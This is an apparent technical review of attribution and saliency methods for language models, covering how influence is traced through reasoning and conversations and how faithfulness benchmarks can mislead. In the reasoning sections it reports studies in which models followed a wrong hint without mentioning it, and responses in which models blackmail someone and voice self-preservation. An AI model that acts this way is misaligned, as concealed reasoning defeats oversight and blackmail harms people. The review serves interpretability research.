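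After training, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass and about an eighth as long as one backward pass on Llama-3.1-8B with HotpotQA questions. These figures include recomputing the attention weights, which programs such as FlashAttention don't store. They apply when the software saved the model's internal vectors while generating the response. For text from an old log without those vectors, we would need a forward pass first, as we would for gradients.

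The two ratios imply that the backward pass took about four times as long as the forward pass. In the IMDb timings, it took only one to one and a half times as long, so AT2 may be less than eight times as fast as an efficient backward pass. The gradient baseline in these experiments back-propagated from the log-probability of a whole sentence, with one backward pass per sentence rather than one per token, which is slower. It predicted the effects of ablation less well than AT2.

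### Where the learned coefficients carry over

AT2 worked about as well when trained on Dolly 15k, a general instruction dataset, as when trained on the task it was tested on. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences. On Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly, AT2 was comparable to a surrogate fitted to many ablations of each example.

The coefficients are specific to one model, so a new model needs its own training run, and a heavily retrained version of an old one probably does too. The large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly through Llama-3.1-8B, which may be why averaging works better on Llama.

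Even with good coefficients, AT2 has two weaknesses. It adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a case where two passages matter only in combination. Like ALTI, it also gives the same scores whichever token the software picks, because attention shapes the whole distribution of next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both.

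## When the answer depends on the model's own reasoning

Suppose a user asks which currency people use in Lima, and the model writes "Peru" in its reasoning, then answers "sol". If we delete "Lima" from the prompt but keep the reasoning, "sol" may be as probable as before, because "Peru" is still there. If the user had asked about Tokyo, the model would have written "Japan" in its reasoning and answered "yen". "Lima" therefore influences the answer mainly by changing the reasoning, and has little influence when the reasoning is held fixed.

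### Fixed text and sampled text

Under teacher forcing, a backward pass from "sol" can reach "Lima" directly through attention, or through the model's internal vectors at the positions of the reasoning tokens. It can't pass through the choice of the reasoning tokens, because a tiny change to the embedding of "Lima" slightly alters the probability of "Peru", but the software still feeds back the same token with the same embedding.

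We can write the two kinds of influence as separate terms. If x is the prompt, r the reasoning and a the answer, the overall probability of the answer is a sum over every reasoning text the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Its gradient with respect to the prompt is the average, over reasoning texts drawn from the model, of

∇p(a | x, r) + p(a | x, r) × ∇log p(r | x)

The first term is the input's influence on the answer with the reasoning held fixed, and the second is its influence through the choice of reasoning. A backward pass from the answer gives the first term for one sample of reasoning. To estimate the second, we would have to sample many responses, run a joint backward pass over the reasoning in each, weight each gradient by the probability of the answer, and average. Reinforcement learning uses the same method to differentiate through random choices, and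 the estimates are noisy. A single response isn't enough, because ∇log p(r | x) measures how the input affects the probability of that reasoning, whether or not the reasoning made the answer likely.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) draws a similar distinction using causal mediation analysis, a method for dividing an effect among the routes it takes. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the problem changes but the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is the part of the problem's effect on the answer that passes through the reasoning.

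Part of a prompt can have a large indirect effect even when the reasoning never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, added each shortened version to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the reasoning, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence.

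*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also reports significant indirect effects from a professor's hint that the reasoning never mentions. A saliency map of the final answer could easily give such a hint a low score, because much of the hint's influence reaches the answer through the text of the reasoning.

### How reasoning changes the scores

Pan and colleagues ran a pilot study of this problem before designing FlashTrace. They gave Qwen3-8B a retrieval task that required combining several pieces of information scattered through a long text. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. According to the main text, they then scored the final answer with AttnLRP, the relevance-propagation method. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer.

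They also measured what share of the known evidence tokens ranked in the top 10% of the prompt. It was 26% when the model answered directly and under 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover about 10%, so when the model reasoned first, the scores were no better than chance at finding the evidence. The ranking excluded the reasoning tokens, so those tokens couldn't have pushed the evidence out of the top 10%.

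The pilot study used only one example, so it can't show how large the effect usually is. The effect is plausible, since reasoning tokens are the immediate source of many answers. Pan and colleagues explain in an appendix that the recovery figures came from an ablation method, not AttnLRP.

### Adding up every path

CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) tries to trace the influence back to the prompt. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) start from a complete attribution matrix, including the columns for earlier output. Any attribution method can supply the scores in the matrix.

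Here is a matrix with invented scores for two prompt tokens, "Lima" and "currency", and two generated tokens, "Peru" and "sol".

| Target token | Lima | currency | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peru** | 1.8 | 0.2 | – |
| **sol** | −0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If we look only at the prompt's scores for "sol", "currency" gets 1.0 and "Lima" gets −0.5, as if "Lima" had counted against the answer. CAGE instead replaces negative scores with zero, then divides each row by its total, which is 2.0 for "Peru" and 4.0 for "sol".

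| Target token | Lima | currency | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peru** | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| **sol** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each cell is now the share of a target token's score that comes directly from one source token. To find the share that comes through "Peru", we multiply the shares along the path. "Lima" gets 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and "currency" gets 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Adding the direct shares gives totals of 0.675 for "Lima" and 0.325 for "currency", which sum to 1.

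For longer responses, matrix algebra does the same bookkeeping. Let A be the second table, with a row of zeros added for each prompt token and a column of zeros for "sol" to make it square. A contains the one-step paths, A² the sums over two-step paths, and so on. The total over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The sum always ends, because each step leads to an earlier token. In the example, A³ is already zero. To explain several target tokens, CAGE adds up their rows of the result.

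### One pass per token again

Filling the matrix takes much more compute than the path calculation. For one target at the end of a 5,000-token response to a 1,000-token prompt, the path calculation uses each of the matrix's 17.5 million cells once, which takes a GPU almost no time.

If we didn't clip and normalize the scores, we could avoid filling it. A backward pass from "sol" gives "Peru" a score of 3.0, and a second pass from 3.0 × log p("Peru") gives the prompt's influence through "Peru". With thousands of reasoning tokens, the second pass could start from the sum of all their log-probabilities, each weighted by its token's score from the first pass, because signed gradient scores can be added before back-propagating. That pass would cover every two-step path at once, and each further pass would cover paths one step longer.

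Clipping and normalizing rule this out, because both need the finished row. CAGE therefore needs a separate row for every generated token that could lie on a path to the answer, including thousands of reasoning tokens that the user never asked about. Computing those rows with gradient × input again takes 47 minutes on the imaginary processor.

Walker and Ewetz reduce the work by using sentences instead of tokens as the units. With ablation, they remove one sentence at a time. With gradients, they compute the full token matrix and then average the scores in the block for each pair of sentences. The averaging makes the graph smaller but doesn't save any backward passes.

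The researchers could have avoided most of the backward passes, at least for integrated gradients, because they average the scores before clipping them. Using one joint target per generated sentence would give the same averages of signed scores. With the 20 integration points they used, a response of 5,000 tokens in 250 sentences would take 5,000 backward passes instead of 100,000.

Ablation also suits sentence-level matrices. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies leave-one-out to every sentence of the prompt and response. With 40 sentences in the prompt and 250 in the response, filling the matrix takes 290 runs. The paper uses the matrix as the explanation and doesn't add up the paths.

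### How much CAGE helps

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models of 4 and 8 billion. They used five scoring methods, three based on altering the text and two on integrated gradients. For each method, they compared CAGE with adding up the prompt's direct scores.

CAGE's largest gains came from a set of arithmetic word problems that mixed the necessary sentences with copies of "Unrelated sentence." Coverage was the fraction of necessary sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the score. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and by 134% at most, from 0.196 to 0.458.

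These gains came mostly from the ablation methods. Here are the coverage figures for integrated gradients:

| Model | Direct scores | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |

The average improvement here is about 4%, and two of the four models did slightly worse. Someone who already uses gradients should therefore expect much less than a 40% improvement.

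CAGE's gains were smaller but more consistent in deletion tests. These tests covered the arithmetic problems, a task of repeating facts from a list, and MorehopQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with an average improvement of 16% on arithmetic and 11% on the other two sets.

### FlashTrace's hops

FlashTrace follows the answer back through the reasoning without computing a row for each token. Its first pass scores every token before the final answer. The second pass, or hop, takes the reasoning as its target span and weights each reasoning token by its first-pass score. FlashTrace can add up the vectors of a whole span before scoring it, so a hop takes one pass however long the reasoning is.

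The final score for a prompt token is

(score from the first pass) + ρ × (score from the second pass)

where ρ is the share of the first pass's total that went to the reasoning. With the shares from the "Lima" example, ρ is 0.75, and "Lima" gets 0 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, the same as with CAGE. The two agree because the reasoning is a single token. In longer reasoning, some of the second pass's score goes to earlier reasoning tokens, and FlashTrace needs more hops to trace it further. Pan and colleagues normally stop after one hop. If the reasoning took 90% of the score in both passes, the prompt would have received 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the total by then. The ranking of the prompt tokens could still be right, but most of the influence would remain untraced.

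To check the approximation, Pan and colleagues built an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately, using Information Flow Routes for the scores. They compared the two on 100 MorehopQA questions, where a lower deletion score is better:

| Method | Time | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive tracing | 11.2 seconds | 0.116 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.72 seconds | 0.128 |

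FlashTrace was about 16 times faster, and its deletion score was 10% worse. That is a reasonable trade, but the exhaustive method took only 11 seconds, which doesn't fit the paper's description of a reduction "from hours to seconds".

The hop itself seems to have contributed little. Without it, FlashTrace scored 0.127 on the same questions, and with two and three hops it scored 0.130 and 0.133. These figures don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that one hop significantly improves faithfulness. A second measure, which also accounts for the size of the scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Exhaustive tracing made a bigger difference, since Information Flow Routes scored 0.146 without it. Tracing the reasoning can evidently help, but a single weighted span may lose important details.

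*Tracing the Evidence* criticizes FlashTrace for following so few steps and instead sums the influence along all paths, with a formula much like CAGE's. In one of its examples, a model reasons about a picture of a police officer whose cap is important evidence. Counting only direct influence ranks the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path raises it to 51st, and summing all paths raises it to 2nd, because the influence runs through many weak connections to words such as "wearing" and "badge".

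The method, VTRACE, can compute the full matrix quickly because it gets the scores from attention weights and value vectors, without back-propagation. It also divides the whole matrix by its largest entry instead of normalizing each row. Explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 for a single span. Leaving out the indirect paths worsened the deletion score on images and text together from 0.187 to 0.273. This effect was much larger than that of FlashTrace's hops, though the models and tasks were different.

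### Tracing through a conversation

The same problem can occur with an AI agent that works over many turns. *Tokengeist* gives an example in which an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Attribution over the whole transcript gives the highest score to the previous turn, which confirms that the booking was canceled but doesn't mention insurance. The claim depended on an earlier decision about eligibility, which the agent had based on the customer's health problem and an insurance record it had looked up using the customer's ID.

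Tokengeist handles this by tracing one turn at a time. It scores the earlier turns, keeps up to three, and repeats the process for any of those that the agent wrote. If it reaches a tool result, such as the output of a database lookup, it jumps to the turn in which the agent called the tool and continues from there. It stops at user and system messages. Finally, it discards links much weaker than the strongest one from the same turn.

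The researchers tested this on conversations with airline, retail and other service agents, using four open models to compute the scores. With averaged attention weights, a single pass over the transcript found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset, while tracing turn by turn found 82% to 94%. Tracing took three to four times as long as a single pass. In the worst case, three branches at each of eight levels would require thousands of attribution calls, but real conversations branch much less.

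Part of this gain doesn't depend on the model's internal workings. When the researchers scored turns by text similarity, the share of sources found on the longer dataset still rose from 40% to 77%, though this method got most of the links between turns wrong. Language models also produced the reference answers, and people decided only the 1.1% of cases in which no two models agreed. The results therefore show that Tokengeist can find where information came from, which is useful for checking a claim, but they don't show that the model's answer depended on that source.

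The published tests don't include gradients, but the procedure would suit them. The tokens in each turn could form one joint target, with one backward pass for each turn the method traces. The reconstructed graphs averaged about 18 turns on the longer dataset, so this would take at most about 18 passes on average, however many tokens the turns contained.

### Objections to tracing influence this way

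Clipping discards real effects. Suppose a warning in the prompt makes a wrong reasoning step less likely, and that step would have made the right answer less likely. The warning helps the answer, and multiplying the two negative scores would correctly give a positive one, but CAGE sets both to zero. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores make the calculation unstable, because signs flip from step to step and totals grow or cancel. In one of their examples without clipping or normalizing, the only text with a visible positive score was a sentence they hadn't asked about.

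Normalizing discards the overall scale of each row. A row with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 becomes identical to a row with scores of 20 and 10, so a word that the model would have written anyway passes back as much influence as one that depended entirely on the prompt.

In a test on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, dropping both steps worsened CAGE's deletion score from 0.186 to 0.214 when the attribution scores came from ablation. When they came from integrated gradients multiplied by attention weights, the deletion score hardly changed, from 0.351 to 0.354. CAGE needs every row because of these two steps, so it would be worth testing whether dropping them also makes little difference with ordinary gradients.

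Multiplying scores along a path also assumes that influence is linear. The score of "Lima" for "Peru" measures how "Lima" changes the probability of writing "Peru", while the score of "Peru" for "sol" measures the effect of "Peru" once it has been written. Their product treats a less probable "Peru" as a partly missing one, but the model would have written something else, perhaps "Peruvian", and still answered "sol". Walker and Ewetz defend the assumption as a common simplification in interpretability research and don't present the graph as a description of the network's computation.

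Macar and colleagues argue that no single reasoning text is enough to establish what caused an answer. They studied responses in which models blackmail someone, and resampled the rest of the reasoning from each sentence onward. If the model expressed the same idea again later, they resampled until it no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Fixed-text methods can't show whether an idea would come back, because they leave everything after the removed sentence unchanged.

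Wei and colleagues argue for working with one text because users often want an explanation of the particular steps in front of them, and because resampling takes much more computation. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations per sentence. At that rate, a 5,000-token response with 250 sentences would need 25,000 continuations averaging about 2,500 tokens each, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations with the 8-billion-parameter model. This is almost four times the arithmetic of the full attribution matrix, and the model would have to generate each continuation one token at a time.

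## How faithful the scores are, and how the tests can mislead

We can't directly observe which prompt tokens a model used, so researchers test saliency maps by deleting text or planting evidence. Each test requires choosing which tokens to count and which output to rescore, and changing those choices can move a method from last place to first.

### Five measures

A deletion curve shows how the response's score falls as we mask source tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones. RISE is the area under this curve. Pan and colleagues compute it in 20 steps of 5% each. If F_k is the response's log-probability after step k, the height of the curve is

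r_k = (F_k − F_masked) / (F_full − F_masked)

so it starts at 1 with the full prompt and ends at 0 with everything masked. Suppose a prompt has four sentences, and masking them lowers the score by 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the total. In that order, the curve runs 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and the area is 0.30. In the reverse order, the area is 0.70. Lower is better.

RISE uses only the order of the scores. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also checks their sizes. If a_k is the share of the total saliency that belongs to tokens not yet masked, MAS is the area under

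r_k + |r_k − a_k|

Saliency scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1 match the four drops exactly, so MAS is also 0.30. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give the same order but the wrong proportions, and MAS rises to about 0.38. (The formula that Pan and colleagues print uses the share already masked, which would penalize a perfect match, so it is probably a slip.)

The top-k drop measures a single deletion:

log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without the k highest-scoring sources)

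If removing the top five tokens lowers the log-probability from −4 to −11, the drop is 7. Higher is better.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole map. We remove random sets of sources, predict each result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. Suppose A, B and C score 3, 1 and 0. Keeping A and B gives a prediction of 4, keeping A alone gives 3, and keeping B and C gives 1. If the actual probabilities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the predictions put the last two in the wrong order and the LDS is 0.5.

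Recovery is the share of known evidence tokens that rank near the top, usually in the top 10%. If 30 of the 40 tokens in a planted sentence rank that high, recovery is 75%, while a random ranking would average 10%. With a 10% cutoff, recovery can't reach 100% when evidence fills more than 10% of the prompt. If it fills a fifth, the maximum is 50%.

### Gradient norms against learned attention

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the L1 gradient norm with AT2, their method that learns how much weight to give each attention head. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four summarization and question-answering datasets, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on two more datasets. AT2 did better on both the top-5 drop and the LDS, whether the sources were tokens or sentences.

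The comparison is limited evidence about gradients in general. Because a norm has no sign, tokens that make the response less likely can rank near the top. Removing them reduces the top-k drop, and the LDS calculation wrongly predicts that keeping them will make the response more likely. Gradient × input has a sign, but it was not among the baselines.

AT2 was also trained on random ablations, which the LDS uses to test scores, so a different kind of test might favor it less.

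### What DeltaTrace's lead depends on

Liang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. These cover finding planted facts, tracking chains of variable assignments, answering questions from several documents, and mathematics. DeltaTrace, their method based on secant slopes, had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. Here are some of the RISE scores for Qwen3-8B:

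| Task | AttnLRP | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MorehopQA | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Retrieving eight facts | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

Part of DeltaTrace's large lead on mathematics and MorehopQA probably comes from a close match between the method and the test. DeltaTrace explains the log-probability of the full response, and the deletion test rescores the full response. Pan and colleagues computed the baselines, including AttnLRP, for the final answer's tokens only, leaving out the reasoning. Liang and colleagues report the same deletion scores for these baselines, to three decimal places, so they probably used the same maps. An answer-only map can explain the answer well and still score badly when the test rescores thousands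 of reasoning tokens.

The mismatch is easy to fix for AttnLRP, because a single backward pass can start from the whole response. Neither paper reports testing this fix. It would probably not close the whole gap, since FlashTrace without its extra hop also starts from the answer alone and still did far better than AttnLRP on MorehopQA.

DeltaTrace and the deletion test both mask tokens with the end-of-sequence token, and DeltaTrace's scores add up to exactly the difference between the test's two endpoints. Repeating the test with a different replacement for the deleted tokens would be a useful check.

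If masking another token makes the response more likely again, the deletion software keeps the curve at its previous low. This can make any method's ranking look better than it is when the ranking mixes supporting and opposing tokens.

Deletion and recovery tests can rank methods differently. When the model had to retrieve eight facts, DeltaTrace found more of the evidence than FlashTrace, 13.6% against 7.7%, but had a worse RISE score. Three of the other methods recovered less than 1%, far below the 10% expected from a random ranking. Their highest scores must have been concentrated outside the evidence, plausibly on the question, which lists all eight keys.

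### Why AttnLRP scores 21% in one paper and 83% in another

One variable-tracking task has three two-step chains of assignments scattered through filler text. The evidence is the assignments in the chain that the question asks about. Pan and colleagues report that AttnLRP recovers 21.2% of this evidence, while Liang and colleagues report 83.4%.

The choice of target can't easily explain this gap, because both papers explain the answer tokens. Pan and colleagues average a separate map for each token, but AttnLRP's signed maps add up exactly, so averaging them gives the same ranking as a joint pass. Both papers take the top 10% of tokens, but Pan and colleagues rank the whole input, including the instructions and the question, while Liang and colleagues rank only the tokens in the passage.

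| Method | Top 10% of the whole input | Top 10% of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6.0% | 26.7% |
| Information Flow Routes | 13.6% | 81.2% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% |
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| DeltaTrace | – | 93.8% |

Other figures support this explanation. On the six tasks with planted facts, where Liang and colleagues kept the original selection of tokens, the two papers report the same recovery rates for AttnLRP. They also report the same deletion score for it on the variable-tracking task, 0.319. The maps therefore seem to be the same, with only the counting changed. Neither paper discusses the gap, though, so this is an inference from their descriptions. Applying both counting rules to one set of maps would settle the question.

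FlashTrace's result hardly changed, although the second result also uses three hops instead of one. FlashTrace may assign little of its score to the instructions and question, or the first test may have treated it differently from the baselines.

Liang and colleagues allow a larger budget for longer chains, 20% of the passage for six steps and 30% for ten, which makes high recovery easier. Across the four variable-tracking tasks, AttnLRP averages 79.0% and FlashTrace 76.6% under their rules, compared with 20% and 66% under the original rules.

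A high score for the question is correct, because the answer depends on it. Under the whole-input rule, this counts against a method because the question's tokens take up places in the top 10%. Ranking only the document's tokens is a better way to find which part of the document mattered.

The reversal is even bigger on HotpotQA. AttnLRP had the lowest recovery of six methods in the FlashTrace paper, at 18.9%, and the highest of seven in the DeltaTrace paper, at 87.5%. The DeltaTrace paper's test ranks whole sentences, selects up to 30% of the text, and counts an example as a success only if the selection includes every supporting fact. DeltaTrace scored 85.4% on this test. With 48 examples, that is 41 successes to AttnLRP's 42, so the two methods are effectively tied.

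### The password test

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), designed a test in which it should be obvious which parts of the prompt matter. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated essay and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed saliency scores for the token "Yin". The hit ratio is the share of the total score that goes to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question, and everything else should score close to zero.

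They tried six existing methods, placing the sentence at different depths in the text. These are the average hit ratios for Mistral-7B, along with those for attention bias optimization (ABO), the method they propose as a remedy:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
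| Token Distribution Dynamics | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% |

TokenSHAP tests random subsets of the prompt, and AtMan weakens attention to tokens and measures the effect. All six existing methods put at least 94% of the score on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. With Llama 2-7B and 4,000 tokens, gradient × input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score. In the heatmap for AT2, much of the misplaced score is on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

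These results are a good reason not to read a saliency score as a percentage of the model's reasons. They are weaker evidence against the rankings, because a hit ratio adds up small errors over thousands of tokens. If the one relevant token scores 10 and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens scores 0.1, the hit ratio is only 9%, even though the relevant token scores 100 times as high as any other.

Dividing the hit ratio by the value it would have if all tokens scored equally corrects for prompt length. With AT2, the average relevant token scored 2.8 times as much as the average token in the short prompt and 7.8 times as much in the long one. By this measure, AT2 improved with length, while the gradient norm stayed poor, with corresponding figures of 1.4 and 1.6.

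Gradients did better in a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the documents. With half the tokens gone, accuracy was 79.6% using the gradient norm, 81.2% using AT2 and 81.7% using ABO, compared with 45.5% when every token had the same score. The gradient norm evidently separated the more useful half of the text from the rest, but it was much worse at finding the few most important tokens. With 95% of the tokens gone, accuracy was 10.1% using the gradient norm, 36.2% using AT2 and 51.2% using ABO.

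The password test also assumes that the essay has no effect on the answer. That is reasonable for the essay's meaning, but the essay also changes the position of the secret sentence and competes with it for attention. Deleting pieces of the essay and measuring the probability of "Yin" would show whether the essay affects the answer.

### Attention bias optimization

ABO was developed from a variation on the password test. Zhang and colleagues gave a model three contradictory passwords and found that it usually chose the first. They then added a number to the attention scores for the second password's sentence before the softmax function turned the scores into weights. As they raised this number, the probability of the second password, "Vin", rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

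To turn this into a saliency method, ABO gives each input token i an adjustable bias αᵢ, shared by every head and layer. It then searches for biases that make the following quantity small:

−log p(target token) + λ × [σ(α₁) + σ(α₂) + …]

The first part falls as the target becomes more likely. In the second part, σ maps each bias into the range from 0 to 1, and λ controls how strongly the method penalizes large biases. The final biases are the saliency scores.

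Each search takes 50 to 200 steps, unless the target's probability settles sooner, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Explaining one token therefore takes about as long as computing 50 to 200 ordinary gradient maps. Explaining all 5,000 targets in the earlier example would take between 3 and 13 days on the imaginary processor. One search for the summed log-probability of the whole response would take two to seven minutes, but would give only one set of scores. Zhang and colleagues say ABO needs little computation, though they also list the computation it needs in large-scale use as a limitation.

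The formula also has a problem. Softmax depends only on differences between attention scores, so lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the model's predictions. The search can therefore always improve its result by lowering all the biases together, which makes the scores depend partly on where it starts and when it stops. The starting values are random, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs.

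The researchers also corrected 45 of 50 wrong answers to mathematics problems by increasing attention to an overlooked word, such as "remaining". This shows that attention biases can change what a model does, but it isn't evidence for ABO's saliency scores, because the researchers picked the words by hand.

### When keeping more text raises the score

Tests that delete whole tokens evaluate only how a saliency map ranks them. To test the full range of scores, Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, treated each score as a probability. Their sufficiency measure, Soft-NS, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, replaces the other embeddings with zeros, and measures how close the model's predictions stay to the originals. Their comprehensiveness measure, Soft-NC, removes tokens with those probabilities and measures how far the predictions move. Both compare the change with the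 effect of a blank prompt, and higher values are better.

Huang and Chan showed in *Grad-ELLM* (January 2026) that these measures depend heavily on the average size of the scores. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while gradient × input kept 19 and got 0.086. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison simply because they left more of the review in place.

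Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the text on average. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, keep 70% without changing how the scores rank. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve, which they call π-Soft-NS or π-Soft-NC.

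They also propose a method of their own, Grad-ELLM. It multiplies each token's value vector by a measure of attention and by the gradient at the attention layer's output, adds up the products, and sets negative totals to zero. The backward pass doesn't have to reach the embeddings, so the method takes hardly longer than reading attention weights. These are the corrected results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five datasets:

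| Scores | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Random scores rank last on sufficiency, as they should, but on comprehensiveness they beat gradient × input and integrated gradients. They also beat gradient × input on one of the two smaller models that Huang and Chan tested. Even on sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained.

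Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models, but its lead is fragile. On one of the smaller models it scored 0.520, compared with 0.517 for the next method. On the other, it would drop from first place to fourth if the average left out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers to include by checking which number did best on each dataset and model, using the same measures. They did not tune the other methods this way.

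Gradient scores do better in ordinary deletion tests. Huang and Chan removed the highest-scoring 5% of tokens at a time from classification prompts and recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B changed its label. The area under the resulting curve, where higher is better, was 0.265 for gradient × input and 0.231 for random scores. When they started from nothing and added the highest-scoring tokens first, the areas were 0.144 and 0.213, where lower is better. Gradient × input therefore contains useful information, even if the corrected comprehensiveness measure doesn't always detect it.

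### Does deletion create unnatural inputs?

Zhao and Shan designed their soft measures partly because a prompt with missing text is unlike the model's usual input, and that alone can change the output. But their version replaces embeddings with zeros, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that this is also unnatural.

The BoolQ results suggest that this is a real problem. A comprehensiveness score of 1 means that the partly deleted prompt changed the predictions as much as a blank one. On one of the smaller models, every method scored above 1.5, and Grad-ELLM scored 2.4. Removing part of the prompt changed the predictions more than removing all of it, so the effect of a partial deletion doesn't always fall between the effects of deleting nothing and deleting everything.

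Deleting tokens can leave unnatural prompts whichever method ranks them, but the comparison between methods is fair only if this affects all rankings equally. It may not, because a method that gives high scores to punctuation or formatting could do well by breaking the prompt's structure early. Comparing each method with random deletion of the same amount of text helps, but it doesn't fully control for this effect because random deletion doesn't target structural tokens.

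Other tests use a less disruptive form of deletion. AT2's tests leave the tokens in place but stop the model from attending to them, while ReAGent substitutes plausible words. Huang and Chan also tried reusing the attention weights from the original prompt, so that deleting a token removes its content without redirecting attention. Gradient × input was among the best methods for sufficiency in this test. However, the test ignores a token's effect on where the model attends, which is a real part of its influence.

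A more basic reply is that some users want to know what deletion does. Someone deciding whether to cut a paragraph from a prompt cares what the model will do without it, even if the shortened prompt is strange, so the test should delete text the way that person would. The objection is much stronger when someone uses the result to explain how the model processed the original prompt.

Planted-evidence tests don't delete any tokens, but they rely on an assumption about which tokens the model used. Using both deletion and planted-evidence tests is safer than using either alone, particularly when the two disagree, as they did for DeltaTrace on the eight-fact task.

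### Do separate passes give better scores?

For signed gradient scores, separate passes can't improve the total, because one joint pass gives the same numbers. Separate passes could matter for gradient norms, because effects on different targets can cancel in a joint pass. None of these comparisons tests whether they do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not compare their joint gradient baseline with the sum of separate norms. Running both versions through the same deletion test would be straightforward for short responses.

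The closest evidence comes from forward-pass methods, and it favors the joint calculation. On MorehopQA, averaging separate Information Flow Routes maps for the answer's tokens gave worse deletion scores than explaining those tokens together using FlashTrace without extra hops. The MAS was 0.228 for the averaged maps and 0.209 for FlashTrace. The gap was much larger on a set of programming exercises, with RISE scores of 0.707 for the averaged maps and 0.013 for FlashTrace. But Pan and colleagues describe the baselines there as explaining only the last line of code, so that result probably reflects the choice of target more than the number of passes.

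Explaining only the last token saves computation, but it did much worse than explaining the whole answer. On HotpotQA, it lowered FlashTrace's evidence recovery from 38.4% to 16.1% and worsened its RISE score from 0.033 to 0.214.

Separate calculations helped a little when Pan and colleagues traced influence through the reasoning. Following each reasoning token individually improved both RISE and MAS, with MAS falling from 0.205 to 0.193, but they tested this on one dataset and without gradients. CAGE, which also needs a row for every reasoning token, gained little in coverage when it used integrated gradients.
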